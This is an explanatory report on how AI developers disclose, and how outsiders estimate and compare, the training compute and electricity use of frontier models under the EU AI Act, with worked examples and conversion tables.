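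That result comes from fairly small models, and the proportion could be quite different at a frontier company. IBM's costs suggest that it can be higher. The company told the index's researchers that its eight-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for finding good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. Four fifths of the spending was therefore outside the final run, though the share of energy may differ.

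### Figures for use instead of training

Two studies from 2025 drew much attention as signs of greater openness, but neither gives a training figure. Google's study, published in August, covers the energy used to answer prompts in its Gemini app. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, including the AI chips, ordinary processors and memory, idle machines kept ready in case demand rises, and the data centre's overhead. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

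That study is useful mainly because Google explained what its measurement covered and showed how much that choice affects the result. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain what counted as an average query or which equipment the figure covered. Readers therefore can't tell whether the difference between Google's 0.24 watt-hours and OpenAI's 0.34 reflects the models, the users or the accounting.

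Even Google's figure isn't enough to calculate Gemini's total electricity use, because it is a median. A small number of very long tasks could use much of the electricity without changing the median. Calculating the total would require the mean and the number of prompts. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, none of the 13 companies provided detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model.

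Mistral's July 2025 study does include training. The company worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environment agency on the study, a life-cycle assessment of Mistral Large 2 that also counts hardware manufacturing. Besides the 20,400 tonnes of emissions mentioned earlier, Mistral reported 281,000 cubic metres of water for training and 18 months of use, plus 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a response of about 400 tokens. It didn't publish the electricity use behind these figures. Mistral got no points for environmental disclosure in the index because the index scored Medium 3, a newer model that the study doesn't cover.

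Mistral's study is better for assessing the overall climate impact of one model because it covers far more of the life cycle. Google's is better for tracking changes in efficiency over time. Neither would help a regulator check an entry in the Form's training energy field.

### Completed forms and other EU documents

No frontier developer appears to have published its completed Model Documentation Form, although the Code encourages signatories to consider doing so. A company that leaves compute and energy figures out of its model card has no obvious reason to release them in another document.

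Apertus is the most likely exception. Its model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, has a section headed "EU AI Act Transparency Documentation and Code of Practice". The heading doesn't establish that the documents include a completed Form, and Apertus may not need one because it is an open model below the systemic-risk threshold. Either way, the Apertus technical report contains most of the compute and energy information that the Form calls for.

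The Act separately requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source models, to publish a summary of the content used for training, which can easily be mistaken for the Form. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) published one for Apertus 1.5, the successor to the first Apertus models. These summaries follow a Commission template that covers data, such as public datasets and material collected from websites. The template has no field for FLOP or megawatt-hours, so a provider can complete it fully without disclosing either.

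### Reading a figure on a card

A reader who finds a figure should first check what it covers. OpenAI's 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b cover "the training run", but the model card doesn't specify whether that includes the reinforcement learning that followed pre-training. Google noted that its chip-hours for PaLM included some downtime and repeated steps. Both figures are in chip-hours, but PaLM's is closer to the total time the hardware was committed to the job.

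Readers also need to know the type of chip, because a GPU-hour on one chip isn't equivalent to a GPU-hour on another. For energy, they need to know which components the power figure covers. Meta's figure of 700 watts for the H100 covers only the AI chip. The Apertus developers used Nvidia's GH200, a module that combines an AI chip with an ordinary processor, and assumed 560 watts for the pair. Their figure is lower even though it covers more hardware, because it is the power they expected the module to draw, not the maximum it could draw.

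Readers can often tell whether an energy figure was measured or calculated by multiplying the GPU-hours by the chips' rated power. Luccioni and colleagues give 3,500 megawatt-hours for pre-training Llama 4 Scout. Meta's model card lists 5.0 million GPU-hours at 700 watts, which comes to exactly 3,500 megawatt-hours, so the figure was calculated from rated power. The 21,600 megawatt-hours for the older Llama 3.1 405B was calculated the same way. That total is about six times as high, although Luccioni and colleagues present 3,500 as the top of the range for language models.

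The figures for Apertus are harder to reconcile, even though its developers are unusually open. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives about 6 million GPU-hours for the main training run of the 70-billion-parameter model and an estimated 5 gigawatt-hours (5,000 megawatt-hours) of electricity. At 560 watts per GPU, however, 6 million GPU-hours come to only 3.4 gigawatt-hours.

The two figures differ because they have different starting points. The 6 million GPU-hours come from the actual run but exclude failures, downtime and model loading time. The developers based the energy estimate on how long they thought the job would realistically take once the system was working properly, which was 90 days on 4,096 chips. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, or 5 gigawatt-hours at 560 watts per chip. The higher figure is probably closer to the true consumption because it allows for overheads, but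 it describes a typical run of this kind rather than the one that took place.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the successor models, gives roughly 2 million GPU-hours and 1.1 gigawatt-hours for two models, again at 560 watts per GPU. The developers say these hours come from logs and exclude some unlogged phases, post-training, evaluation, small comparison experiments, and time when reserved chips were idle. They also say the whole project was allocated 9 million GPU-hours, which they convert to about 5 gigawatt-hours. The report doesn't make clear when the project began. If the 9 million hours include the original Apertus run, much of the gap between the two totals is older training. If not, the logged runs were less than a quarter of the work on the new models.

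The Apertus 1.5 models also continued from earlier training, which the reported energy figure excludes. Including it, as the Commission's rules require for compute, would raise the larger model's figure from 1.1 to about 6 gigawatt-hours. A reader who compared the reported 1.1 gigawatt-hours with the original model's 5 might conclude that the developers had made training almost five times as efficient.

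## Estimating the figures developers withhold

For most of the leading closed models, the only public figures for training compute are outside estimates, based on whatever has come out about a model's size, chips, training time, cost or test scores. The better estimates are usually within a factor of two or three of the true value, but the weaker ones can be off by a factor of ten or more. Energy estimates normally start from a compute estimate, so they include its errors and add others.

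### Epoch AI's methods

The main public source is Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models. *Estimation*, a part of the database's documentation, describes how Epoch AI fills in missing values. If a developer has published a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, Epoch AI uses them to calculate the number of operations. It prefers this architecture-based approach because the hardware-based one usually involves guessing the utilisation. But closed developers rarely publish either the parameter count or the number of training tokens.

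The hardware-based approach works with less information. OpenAI wrote that ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia V100s. Epoch AI assumed that training used 16-bit numbers, because a large company was training the model in 2020. It also assumed 30% utilisation, which gives an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the top of the range Epoch AI considers typical, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

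For newer models, the number of chip-days is often a guess too. The GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. For xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3, Epoch AI combined the training time and available hardware with public statements by the company and Elon Musk.

When a developer discloses too little for other methods, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It collects models with known compute and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score, and takes the median of these values. Newer models need less compute to reach the same score, so for the leading models of 2024 Epoch fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. This method produced the estimates for GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP)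 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10^25 FLOP).

Researchers estimate training compute from price only as a last resort. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the known cost of training and the rate that the cloud company Scaleway charged for chips.

Each database entry has one of three confidence ratings, which Epoch AI defines as 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. A hardware-based estimate counts as confident if only the utilisation is unknown. One that relies on credible ranges for the chips and the training time is usually speculative, and Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example. The rating describes the least certain of an entry's compute, parameter and data figures, so the compute figure may be more certain than the rating indicates.

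### From a price to a range: Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 without a compute figure. Its comments suggested that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", and Epoch AI used that cost to estimate training compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list gives a single figure of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the geometric mean of the range's endpoints.

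The list doesn't give the hourly price behind that range, but a few illustrative assumptions reproduce the range. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per hour.

| Training cost | Price per H100-hour | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2.00 | 30% | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| $50 million | $2.00 | 40% | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| $70 million | $1.25 | 50% | 1.0 × 10^26 |

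The top of the range requires a generous reading of "a few tens of millions", cheap chips and good utilisation together, so the lower half seems more likely. If Anthropic's figure also included the cost of failed runs or data, the final run used less compute than any row suggests.

The estimate for Claude Opus 4, a larger model from later in 2025, rests on less evidence. Epoch AI reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably used 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP and that Opus 4 had almost certainly used more, perhaps about as much as GPT-4.5 or Grok-3. From this it derived a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the list records 1.5 × 10^26 as speculative. The comparison is loose, since the list puts Grok-3 at seven times the compute of GPT-4.5.

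### How the estimates have held up

The most systematic test covers only the benchmark method. Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time, estimated each one's compute from its benchmark scores and compared the estimate with the known figure. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, against a true figure of 7.9 × 10^24, and the estimate for a Llama 3 model was 2.0 × 10^25, against 6.3 × 10^24. These estimates would have wrongly placed both models above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The test may overstate the method's accuracy, because it includes only models from developers that disclose their compute, while the method is meant for models from developers that don't.

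Disclosures by Inflection, an American start-up, provide a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Inflection reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2 and said that the stronger Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the weaker model had used. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 20% more than the estimate. However, Inflection was an outsider and was probably estimating GPT-4's compute too.

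In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' pre-training loss, which is a better test of whether outsiders had ranked the models correctly. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), gives the values. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, 0.904, which fits Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI had built o1 on a model comparable to GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, in line with its larger compute estimate. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet both have a loss of 0.279, and Epoch AI's estimates for them, made by two different methods, were within 6% of each other.

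The loss values don't show how much compute was used, so all of these estimates could still be too high or too low by the same factor. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the two companies measure loss on different data. The values therefore can't be used to rank one company's models against the other's either.

### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

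On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to 凤凰网, California and New York use 10^26 operations as the threshold in their laws on frontier models.

Epoch AI's list of large models stops in mid-2025, so the statement can't be used to test any of its estimates directly. The closest is its estimate for Opus 4, recorded as 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the Opus models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP and Anthropic didn't shrink its training runs between generations, that figure was too high, although the lower half of the estimate's range could still be right. Epoch AI separately projected from past trends that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the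 start of 2027. That now looks less likely, since one of the most prolific frontier developers has contributed few of them. Epoch AI doesn't appear to have responded to the statement yet.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov explains in detail what he got wrong when he estimated that the original training of the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He had worked backwards from the price Anthropic charges customers, assuming a profit margin to get the cost of serving a token. He then assumed a utilisation to convert that cost into a number of active parameters, and a number of training tokens per parameter to estimate the amount of training data.

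| | Original estimate | After Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

Nesov now thinks that Anthropic's chips used less of their capacity when serving customers than he had assumed. That would make each token more expensive to produce, so the same price implies a smaller model. The parameter count enters the compute formula twice, because the number of training tokens depends on it, so overestimating the parameters by 44% doubles the result. He also halved the number of training tokens per parameter, which accounts for the rest of the change. The revised figure is not independent evidence, because he chose the new inputs to fit Anthropic's limit.

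In its statement, Anthropic didn't name the models or say how far off the public estimates were. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the limit includes reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether it includes generating synthetic data, so a model below Anthropic's limit could have a higher figure under the EU's cumulative definition.

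Outsiders may have overestimated partly because Anthropic has so much computing capacity. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the illustrative $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that. The spending could cover a run many times larger, but a developer also uses its chips for other work. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

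### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation

Benchmark scores used to reflect mainly pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a developer could replace $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the newer post-training. An outsider who estimated the cheaper run's compute from its benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to older models, would overestimate it about ninefold.

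In released models too, a higher capability score doesn't always mean a lower pre-training loss. OpenAI's o3 has a higher pre-training loss than GPT-4.5 but scores 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to 凤凰网. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss but are about ten points apart on that index. Epoch AI doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate the compute of reasoning models, so its list has no compute figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI still lists these three because they probably build on models already above 10^25 FLOP and because their developers had the hardware.

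Post-training compute is also growing quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, though not for much more than a year. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would reach 10% after four months and match pre-training after eight. An outsider who estimated pre-training compute exactly but left out post-training would underestimate the total by about 1% at the start and 50% after eight months.

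Synthetic data causes errors in the same direction. The number of tokens a model trained on doesn't include those that another model generated and the developer discarded, although the Commission's rules can count the compute used to generate them. Epoch AI defines its figures for GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 to cover only the final training run. It leaves open whether to count the compute behind a larger model that generates data for a smaller one.

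Distillation can distort compute estimates based on benchmark results. A small model that learned from a large one scores well for its size, so an estimate based on its scores will be too high for its own training but may be too low for the two models combined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, removed this doubt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by saying that its training hadn't involved a larger or more expensive model, but developers seldom make such statements.

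It can be hard to tell where one model's training ends. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic continue pre-training existing models between releases. If so, several releases share one base, and their cumulative figures rise with each release even though no single stage of training was especially large. Epoch AI includes the base model's pre-training in the total but records fine-tuning in a separate column, so a reader who wants a figure close to the EU's definition has to add the two.

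### From compute to energy

To turn a compute estimate into an energy estimate, an outsider needs to know the type of chip, its utilisation and the overheads of the server and the building. The next table converts Epoch AI's compute range for Claude Opus 4 into energy. Anthropic hasn't published the hardware for that model, so the calculation assumes H100s at their rated 700 watts.

| Step | Low | High | High ÷ low |
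|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 |
| Chips alone, at 50% or 30% utilisation | 19,700 MWh | 131,000 MWh | 6.7 |
| Whole site, at 1.55 or 1.97 times the chips | 30,500 MWh | 258,000 MWh | 8.5 |

The lower site multiplier combines the server overhead of 1.41 measured by Latif and colleagues with a PUE of 1.1. The higher one comes from Epoch AI's formula for a model's power draw, which uses a server overhead of 1.82 and a PUE of 1.08. The 1.82 is the rated power of an eight-chip server divided by the rated power of its chips. This ratio is reasonable for estimating peak power, as the formula is meant to do. Multiplying that peak power by the training time would overstate the energy used, because servers draw well below their rated power on average, as Newkirk and colleagues found.

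The last row assumes the worst case at every step, but the errors are unlikely to all point the same way. If they are independent, the overall uncertainty comes from adding the squares of their logarithms and taking the square root. This gives a central figure of about 89,000 megawatt-hours, with an error of a factor of 2.1 either way, compared with a factor of 2 for compute alone. Nearly all the uncertainty about energy therefore comes from compute, and better data on cooling would hardly reduce it. A wrong assumption about the chip would matter more, since every energy figure in the table would halve if Anthropic used chips that do twice as many operations per watt-hour.

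An outsider who knows the number of chips and the training time can estimate energy use without a FLOP count. Nesov put the Opus 4 series at about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute before Anthropic's statement and 25,000 after it. Both of his compute figures correspond to roughly 90 days of training at 40% utilisation. At 990 watts per chip and a PUE of 1.1, the estimated electricity use falls from 118,000 to 59,000 megawatt-hours. His compute estimate fell to a quarter but the energy estimate only halved, because he also switched from assuming 8-bit arithmetic to 16-bit, which halves a chip's speed but has much less effect on its power draw.

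Evidence from data centres is most useful for setting limits. The two versions of Nesov's estimate imply average power draws of 54 and 27 megawatts. A permit limiting the training site to 40 megawatts would rule out the first version. Satellite images can help to date a run, since a developer can't train in a building that doesn't yet have a roof or cooling equipment. Epoch AI tracks individual sites, and its posts collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* list Colossus 1, then Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, then Meta's Prometheus as the site with the most computing capacity.

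Permits and photographs of a site don't show which job its chips are running. A site may train several models, serve customers at the same time, or handle only part of a run that extends over several sites. Ownership isn't a reliable guide either, because some large developers mainly rent their capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the capacity that five large developers use, but its figures are for whole companies, and dividing them among models requires internal records that outsiders lack.

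Developers have published very little that outsiders could use to check their estimates of training energy. Inference estimates can be roughly checked in one case. The widely repeated claim of 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT request was about nine times the loosely defined figure Sam Altman later gave.

### Which questions an outside estimate can answer

The Commission expects a provider's own estimate to be within 30% of the true figure. The next table compares that margin with Epoch AI's three confidence ratings, though the two are not quite equivalent because the ratings are 90% intervals.

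| Margin of error | Possible true value if the estimate is 10^25 FLOP | Estimate needed to place a model above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, 30% | 7.0 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| "Confident", factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| "Likely", factor of 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 to 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| "Speculative", factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

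An outside estimate can settle a model's status only when the model is far from the threshold. Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, is above 10^25 on any of these margins. Many models are closer. Epoch AI counted 33 that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more in mid-2025, and another 22 that it thought were below but couldn't confidently rule out. A regulator could use this list to decide which providers to ask for figures, but not to show that one of the 22 had failed to notify the Commission.

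Order-of-magnitude estimates are safer than precise ones. Public evidence is good enough to show that GPT-4 took far more compute than GPT-3, whose figure OpenAI published, and that training a frontier model uses tens or hundreds of gigawatt-hours rather than one or a thousand. That is precise enough for a grid planner, but not for a customer comparing the footprints of two similar models.

Growth rates can be more accurate than the estimates behind them. If every figure in a series is twice the true value, the growth rate is still correct. Errors in spending figures are probably close to constant in this way, so You's finding that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year is likely to be more reliable than any estimate for a single Claude model. Trends in compute per model are less reliable because the errors change over time. With training efficiency improving around sixfold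 a year, a benchmark curve that nobody updates will overestimate new models' compute by more each year, and the estimates will show growth even if training runs stay the same size.

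## Checking whether two figures can be compared

A reader can compare two training figures if they count the same things, but the comparison shows which model used more only if the difference between the figures is larger than their combined error. The order of the checks below matters because failing an early one can make the later ones pointless. For example, error margins hardly matter if one figure is in tonnes of carbon dioxide and the other is in FLOP.

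| Check | Mismatches a reader can correct | Mismatches a reader can't correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same quantity | GPU-hours against FLOP, given the chip type and a utilisation; location-based emissions against megawatt-hours, given the emissions rate | Market-based emissions; totals that combine training with use |
| 2. Same boundary | Chips against the whole site, given the server overhead and PUE; a missing base model that has its own public figure | All runs against the final run, if the developer gives no breakdown |
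| 3. Same treatment of synthetic data, distillation and failed runs | Anything the developer lists separately | Discarded samples, closed parent models and failed runs that nobody recorded |
| 4. Measured or estimated | A known bias, such as software that reads too low | An unstated method |
| 5. Stated error | None, but the error sets how large a gap has to be | A missing error, which the reader has to guess |

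How many of these checks a reader can complete depends on where the figures come from. Two entries from the Model Documentation Form use the same units and come with method notes, so they normally pass the first check. They are more likely to fail the second or third, for example because one provider used the narrow definition of training compute and the other used the cumulative one. An AI Office official who notices this can ask for the missing item. A national authority that has two entries rounded to a power of ten can do much less.

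Two voluntary model cards often give GPU-hours for different chips, with little detail on what the hours cover. The reader has to fill the gaps with published values for similar hardware, and the developer has no duty to answer questions.

An official who checks a Form entry against the same provider's model card might be comparing figures that count different things. The developer in the earlier example used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to update parameters and 2 × 10^24 to generate private data. It could correctly report 9 × 10^24 on its card and 1.1 × 10^25 in the Form. A card figure higher than the Form entry is more surprising, because the Form's figure should normally cover more, but it can still have an innocent explanation, such as a card that includes failed experiments.

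### Converting quantities and boundaries

In an invented example, one model card lists 3 million GPU-hours on A100s and another lists 2 million on H100s. At 40% utilisation, the first run took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the second 2.8 × 10^24, so the run with fewer hours used about twice the compute. That ranking is fairly safe, because it would reverse only if the A100 run had more than 2.1 times the utilisation of the H100 run. At rated power, though, the H100s used only 17% more electricity (1,400 megawatt-hours against 1,200), so a reader can't use the compute comparison in place of the energy comparison, or vice versa.

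Differences in hardware boundary are usually the easiest to correct, because server overhead and PUE vary within fairly narrow limits. Differences in which runs the figures include are much harder to correct. No single factor works for them, because work outside the final run can add half as much again, as at the Allen Institute for AI, or several times as much, as IBM's costs suggest.

If one developer counted an item and the other didn't, it's generally better to subtract the item from the first figure than to add a guess to the second, because the developer that counted it is more likely to have recorded its size. To estimate the compute used to generate private synthetic data, a reader needs the generating model's size and the number of tokens it produced, including discarded ones. Developers seldom publish these numbers.

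### Small models that learned from large ones

Distillation can make it misleading to compare two correct figures. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of private text, all generated by a dense parent model with 400 billion parameters. Generating the text took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and training the small model took 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so the cumulative total under the Commission's rules is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A second developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters from scratch on 14 trillion tokens of ordinary text and also gets 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

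The totals match, but the first model depended on a much larger parent model. If the parent's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and including it would raise the first model's total about 22-fold. If a voluntary model card gave only the 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP used to train the small model, a reader might conclude that the first developer was more than 17 times as efficient as the second.

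Whether to add the parent's training depends on what is being estimated. An estimate of the extra electricity the small model required should leave it out, because the parent already existed, while an estimate of what a newcomer would need to build the same model from nothing should include all of it. Dividing the parent's compute among the small models made from it gives each a share that changes whenever the developer makes another one. With ten small models, each share would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and an eleventh would reduce the other ten shares after they had been reported.

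It's therefore clearer to list the parent model's compute separately than to include it in the total. A reader can do this for a model distilled from Llama 3.1 405B, because the figures needed to calculate the parent's compute are public. If the parent is closed, the reader has only an outside estimate, and if it is unnamed, the reader has no figure to list.

### Two equal compute figures

Suppose two providers each report 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and each figure is within the 30% margin that the Commission allows. Both true values then lie between 1.4 and 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so one model could have used up to about 1.86 times as much training compute as the other.

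In general, if both figures have an error of e (0.3 for 30%) and their reported ratio is R, the true ratio lies between

R × (1 − e) ÷ (1 + e) and R × (1 + e) ÷ (1 − e)

The ranking is certain only if this range is entirely above or entirely below 1. The next table applies this test to other pairs, including some with outside estimates that Epoch AI rates "confident", meaning within a factor of 3.

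| Errors | True ratio if the figures are equal | Gap needed to settle the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on both | 0.82 to 1.22 | 1.22 times |
| 30% on both | 0.54 to 1.86 | 1.86 times |
| 30% on a provider's figure, a factor of 3 on an outside estimate | 0.23 to 3.9 | Up to 4.3 times |
| A factor of 3 on both | 0.11 to 9 | 9 times |

These are worst cases. If the errors are independent and every value within the 30% margin is equally likely, then when two reported figures are equal, the ratio of their true values will be between about 0.66 and 1.52 nine times in ten. That's good enough for a rough comparison, but someone who has to defend a ranking to the lower-ranked provider should use the full range.

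When two figures share the same error, it can cancel out in the comparison. If both providers assumed 50% utilisation but achieved 40%, each figure is 25% too high, but the ratio between them is exactly right. Two estimates made by the same mediocre method can therefore give a better comparison than two made by different good methods. Using different methods can also create a difference that isn't real. Given the average gap that Erben and colleagues found between chip-based and token-based compute figures, a 40% difference between one developer's chip-based figure and another's token-based figure may come entirely from the method.

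The fourth check is partly meant to find such cases. A reader who has the inputs for both approaches should calculate each model's compute both ways and compare figures calculated the same way. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's science service, discusses verifying declared training runs by checking whether different methods agree, and the need for standardised methods.

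### Two energy figures on different boundaries

This example is also invented. Developer A reports 20 gigawatt-hours for the final training run, calculated from its chips' rated power. Developer B reports 30 gigawatt-hours for all runs in the project combined, metered at the data centre. B appears to have used 50% more energy.

Both figures are for training electricity, so they pass the first check. They fail the second because A's figure leaves out server and building overhead, while B's includes runs that A's doesn't. The most convenient common boundary is the whole site's electricity use during the final run. For A, multiplying 20 gigawatt-hours by the server overhead of 1.41 that Latif and colleagues measured and an assumed PUE of 1.2 gives about 34 gigawatt-hours. For B, if the other runs together took half as much energy as the final one, the final run took 30 ÷ 1.5, or 20 gigawatt-hours.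 On these assumptions, A used about 70% more electricity than B.

The result depends on two assumptions, so the next table varies both. The lower multiplier for A combines a PUE of 1.1 with a server overhead of 1.2, which is plausible if the chips were less busy.

| A's site energy ÷ rated chip energy | B's other runs, compared with its final run | A, final run (GWh) | B, final run (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
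| 1.69 | 50% | 34 | 20 |
| 1.69 | 10% | 34 | 27 |
| 1.32 | 50% | 26 | 20 |
| 1.32 | 10% | 26 | 27 |

A comes out higher in three of the four cases. B comes out higher when A's multiplier times (1 + B's share of other runs) exceeds 1.5. A's final run probably used more electricity, but a reader couldn't responsibly say how much more.

Comparing all runs instead would require a guess about A's failed experiments, which A hasn't mentioned. Comparing the chips alone would require B's server overhead and PUE, which aren't needed if the comparison uses B's site meter reading. When several common boundaries are possible, the best is usually the one that requires the fewest guesses.

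### The Commission's power to set a method

A common method for measuring and calculating these figures would make much of this work unnecessary. Article 53(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission set one through a delegated act, a binding measure that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 53.5*, refers in particular to Annex XI's compute and energy items and gives the aim as "comparable and verifiable documentation". The power covers only that documentation, so developers could still choose their own measurement boundaries for voluntary model cards. The completed documents would also stay confidential.

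The Commission doesn't appear to have begun a delegated act. At an online event in November 2024, Laura Jugel, a legal officer at the AI Office, said the office had asked standards groups to look for a method that would make documentation comparable. Her colleague Kilian Gross said the method could go into a delegated act once it existed (Kroet, 2024, *EU Commission aims to regulate environmental impact of AI through delegated act*). In *Commission working on study to develop AI model energy efficiency framework* (2024), a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission could, if necessary, use a delegated act to go beyond what the Code provided.

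Two years later the method is still missing. In October 2026 the European Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives for energy data, in effect asking about a plan that had stalled at its first step.

### The study and the consultation

The work towards a method is taking place mainly in a study on energy-efficient, low-emission AI, which the Commission put out to tender in 2024. According to White & Case, the study is expected to estimate AI's current and future carbon footprint, provide a framework for measuring progress on the Act's energy objectives, and possibly include an energy and emissions label.

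The consultation for the study opened in April 2026 to AI developers and deployers, from start-ups to large firms, and to their component and service suppliers. Companies had to express interest by 10 May, five days before it closed, according to Nemko Digital's *EU Consultation on AI Energy Consumption Signals New Era of Transparency* (2026). Those who registered received an anonymous online questionnaire, according to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*. The AI Office said it would publish a summary of the aggregated answers, but doesn't appear to have done so by early December 2026.

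The questions give some idea of what a framework might require. Jones (2026), in *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight*, lists computational resources (including FLOP, number format and power draw), electricity consumption, and hardware details such as chip configuration, location and data centre overhead. Respondents could also be asked about measurement methods, assumptions and energy supply. With this information, a reader could do nearly every conversion in the first two checks without guessing. Number format would be particularly useful for converting FLOP into electricity.

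The list is weaker on the third check because it doesn't mention failed runs, synthetic data or parent models. Even with perfect meters, two developers would still report different figures if one measured only the final run and the other measured the whole year.

### What a label would show

The label is still only a possibility, and the Commission hasn't published a design. The main difficulty is deciding what to measure. A single grade for training and inference would depend on how much use the Commission assumed. A grade for training alone would favour distilled models unless it also counted the training of the models they were distilled from.

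Inference energy would be easier to label than training energy. *AI Energy Score*, a voluntary scheme from Salesforce, Hugging Face, Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University, already tests models on specified tasks and hardware. It uses CodeCarbon, which tends to underestimate energy use, but a similar error on every model would barely affect the ranking. An inference label would help customers choose between models, but it wouldn't help anyone check the Form's training energy field.

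Data centres are getting a label sooner, and the two labels are easy to confuse. The European Commission's *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector* (2026) plans the first data-centre labels for 2027. The Commission has since approved the rating scheme, subject to a two-month period for the Parliament and the Council, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. The proposal Jones describes grades sites on PUE and on water use per unit of computing energy.

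For training figures, this could replace an assumed PUE with an official one. In the 20 and 30 gigawatt-hour example, that would determine one of A's two multipliers, if A trained in the EU. But the label rates the building, so an efficient data centre would get a good grade even if the training run in it were wasteful.

### Standards for measuring AI's energy use

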